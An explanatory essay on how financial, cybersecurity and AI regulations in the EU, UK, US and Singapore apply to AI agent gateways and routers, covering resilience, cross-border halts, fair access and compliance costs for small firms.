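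Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. UK regulators can also order a supplier to do or stop doing something, so their formal powers are stronger than those of the EU's overseers. But they oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so a cloud firm's agent platform would be outside the regime until it became such a service.

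### What one bank can't find out

Banks already have to check their own suppliers, but Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that separate checks can't reveal a dependency that a whole sector shares. Regulators may therefore need to check the suppliers too.

Part of the problem arises inside a single firm. In one of Shelby's examples, the same model provider supports a bank's customer-service assistant, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Each use may be non-critical on its own, but the bank would lose them all at once if the provider failed. The bank can find this dependence by reviewing its own uses of the provider, but it can't review its competitors' uses.

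Suppose five banks each use a different agent gateway, and all five gateways scan tool calls with the same AI model. Each bank's register lists a different gateway, and each bank may reasonably conclude that its competitors would keep working if its own gateway failed. If the model's developer has an outage, all five gateways lose their scanners at once. Somebody could discover the shared model by combining the five registers, but only if the registers also listed the gateways' own suppliers.

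DORA's supervisors combine registers, which partly answers Shelby's point, but the registers are only as complete as the banks' knowledge. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

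The same survey found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Concern about critical dependencies was high or severe among 40% of respondents, and respondents expected that share to reach 63% within three years. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so the figures for systems depend heavily on those firms.

Shelby also points out that resilience rules mostly address outages. UK financial firms must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, usually in hours. But an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. If a gateway's scanner slowly stops recognising new attacks, every measure of availability will look normal. Shelby therefore proposes setting a limit on wrong answers as well as lost hours. This seems sensible but is harder to enforce, because someone has to find out which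 answers were wrong. Shelby illustrates the proposal with invented cases and hasn't tested it on real firms.

Central banks share the concern about common suppliers. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), cyberattacks and operational failures threaten the financial system more as AI agents and open-weight models improve. These models also tie financial firms more closely together, because many firms rely on the same technology and suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns in 2024. In October 2025 it found that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on it. The risk is plausible, but neither body has estimated how likely a joint failure is.

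### Rules outside finance

The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity rules for 18 sectors and names DNS providers, cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks. Companies must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for recovery. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and report again within a month of that notification. For a cloud service or content delivery network, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but most missed the deadline.

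A hosted agent gateway probably counts as a cloud service under NIS2, because the definition can include software that customers use over the internet. But NIS2 mostly exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, though DNS providers have to comply at any size. A router company with 40 staff could serve thousands of organisations and still be exempt.

A different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software that organisations install themselves. Its first reporting duties, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers, took effect in September 2026. Companies that sell software in the EU now have 24 hours to give an early warning when attackers exploit a flaw in it or seriously compromise its security. The October attack on LiteLLM seems to be the kind of event the law is meant to cover, at least for paid versions. Lighter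 rules apply to free open-source projects.

The EU's AI Act applies to the developers of the models behind agents. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice suggests a first report within two days for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious security breach. An ordinary outage wouldn't normally count as a serious incident under the Act. A router that only forwards prompts isn't a model provider, so these duties don't apply to it.

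The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, would require human oversight and records of what a system did. Lawmakers have postponed these rules to December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shelby concludes that firms can't wait until then to deal with outages, because the resilience rules already apply.

The United States has concentrated on voluntary standards. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations can identify their agents, limit what they may do and trace actions back to them. NIST planned to build on existing standards such as OAuth and asked for comments on MCP. The project could eventually help separate intermediaries recognise one another's agents, but it doesn't require a gateway to stay available or to accept anybody.

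Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit agents' tools and permissions before deployment, assign responsibility to particular people, and require human approval at important points. It also recommends testing and monitoring agents and training users. A gateway is a convenient place to apply several of these measures, but the framework is aimed mainly at the organisations that deploy agents.

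| Rule | Force in late 2026 | Agents' conduct | Intermediary's resilience | Treatment of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI-IOSCO principles | Applied by national authorities | No | Yes, with a two-hour recovery aim | Yes, fair and open access |
| DORA | Binding | No | Yes, with direct oversight of 19 suppliers | Contract and exit terms for financial firms |
| UK critical third parties regime | Binding on nine suppliers | No | Yes | Communication during incidents |
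| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | No | Yes | Some incident warnings |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties binding | No | Security of software | Some security warnings |
| AI Act, most capable models | Binding | Partly, through duties to reduce serious risks | Security of the model | No |
| NIST agent identity work | Voluntary | Yes, identity and permissions | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes | Only indirectly | Information and training |

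Almost all the binding rules on intermediaries concern resilience, while most guidance on what agents may do is voluntary. A gateway could therefore comply with every resilience rule and still let every harmful tool call through. Rule 15c3-5, which requires US brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, has no general equivalent for agents.

### A router that no list includes

Suppose a hosted router has 40 staff, €8 million in turnover and 6,000 business customers. It hasn't developed a model, so the AI Act's duties for model providers don't apply. It is too small for NIS2 in most cases, and no financial regulator has designated it as critical. European banks that use it must get certain contract terms, such as help during incidents. For important functions, they also need rights to inspect the router and an orderly way to leave it. A hotel chain or hospital using the same router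 gets only the terms it negotiates. Privacy and contract law still apply, but they don't require the router to recover from an outage within any set time.

Regulators could designate such a company, since DORA's criteria don't include a minimum number of staff. But both lists cover only dependence within finance, so a router that every airline used could fail to meet either test even if an outage there would stop travel across a continent.

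### Halts across borders

Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and European regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers. The memorandum should help them share information during an outage, but it doesn't give either side the power to stop an agent that runs on a server in Virginia, uses a gateway in Dublin and spends money in London.

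In October 2026 the UK government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A foreign company with no staff or property in the UK could still refuse, and two governments might give the same gateway conflicting orders.

Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk they examine, and for some risks no existing body is. Halting agents across borders seems to be one such case. Regulators could agree in advance whose order to halt applies to which agents, and practise halts with the operators.

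### Who has to be let in?

Rules on fair access have the most gaps. The CPMI-IOSCO principles protect banks that want to join a payment system, but not a developer whose agent a gateway has excluded. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a registry that hosts tools must normally give reasons when it removes one for breaking its terms, and larger platforms must also consider complaints. These duties don't extend to a service that only carries traffic, so a gateway that blocks the same tool may not have to tell the publisher why.

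The EU's Digital Markets Act puts stricter duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In early October 2026, the European Commission had a draft plan to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). Gatekeepers must let customers move their data and may not use business customers' private data to compete with them. These duties would help a company move its agents to another cloud, but they wouldn't require an online shop to admit those agents.

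Another EU law, the Data Act, makes it easier to leave any cloud service, including smaller ones. Customers can generally give two months' notice and then move within 30 days, and from January 2027 providers may not charge them for switching. The law should help customers export logs and settings, but not move users' permissions.

### Do heavy duties protect the largest firms?

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and recovery tests over many customers, so new duties could drive out small gateways and leave everyone dependent on the few firms that regulators worry about. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites around the law's start in May 2018. In the first week, their use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Sites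 were more likely to drop small vendors, and vendor concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of the year, so the study supports the worry about entrenchment but doesn't show that entrenchment lasts.

Official status could attract customers, because banks might treat a supervised supplier as the safe choice. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the regime, according to Business Quarter. They may simply want clear rules. The FCA stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation.

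Regulators can increase a supplier's duties with the number of organisations that depend on it. The existing regimes do this crudely, by placing the heaviest duties on a short list of suppliers. A more gradual scale would work better, because a threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there or to split its business in two.

If a set of duties costs every gateway €500,000 a year, a gateway with 50 customers pays €10,000 per customer, 100 times as much as the €100 paid by one with 5,000. Scaling the duties to size reduces this gap but doesn't remove it. If they instead cost €20,000 plus €50 per customer, the small gateway pays €450 per customer and the large one pays €54, so the small gateway still pays about eight times as much.

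The cost of supervision can also be scaled to the supplier. DORA's fees depend on turnover, and UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

However, counting dependants is difficult. LiteLLM's maintainers can't tell how many organisations run its free software, and some of those organisations don't know they run it. A raw count also gives a hobbyist the same weight as a hospital. Regulators would need to consider how important the customers' work is and how quickly they could switch to another provider, as they already do for finance under DORA's criteria.

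Some small companies would still face heavy duties, because a few engineers can maintain software that thousands of organisations use. Exempting these companies would leave out some of the most dangerous dependencies. Regulators could start with inexpensive duties for every company, such as promptly revoking leaked keys and reporting break-ins to customers. LiteLLM's staff knew in May 2026 that they had to revoke the key an attacker used in October, and revoking it would have cost almost nothing. Regulators could reserve expensive audits for gateways that many organisations can't easily replace.
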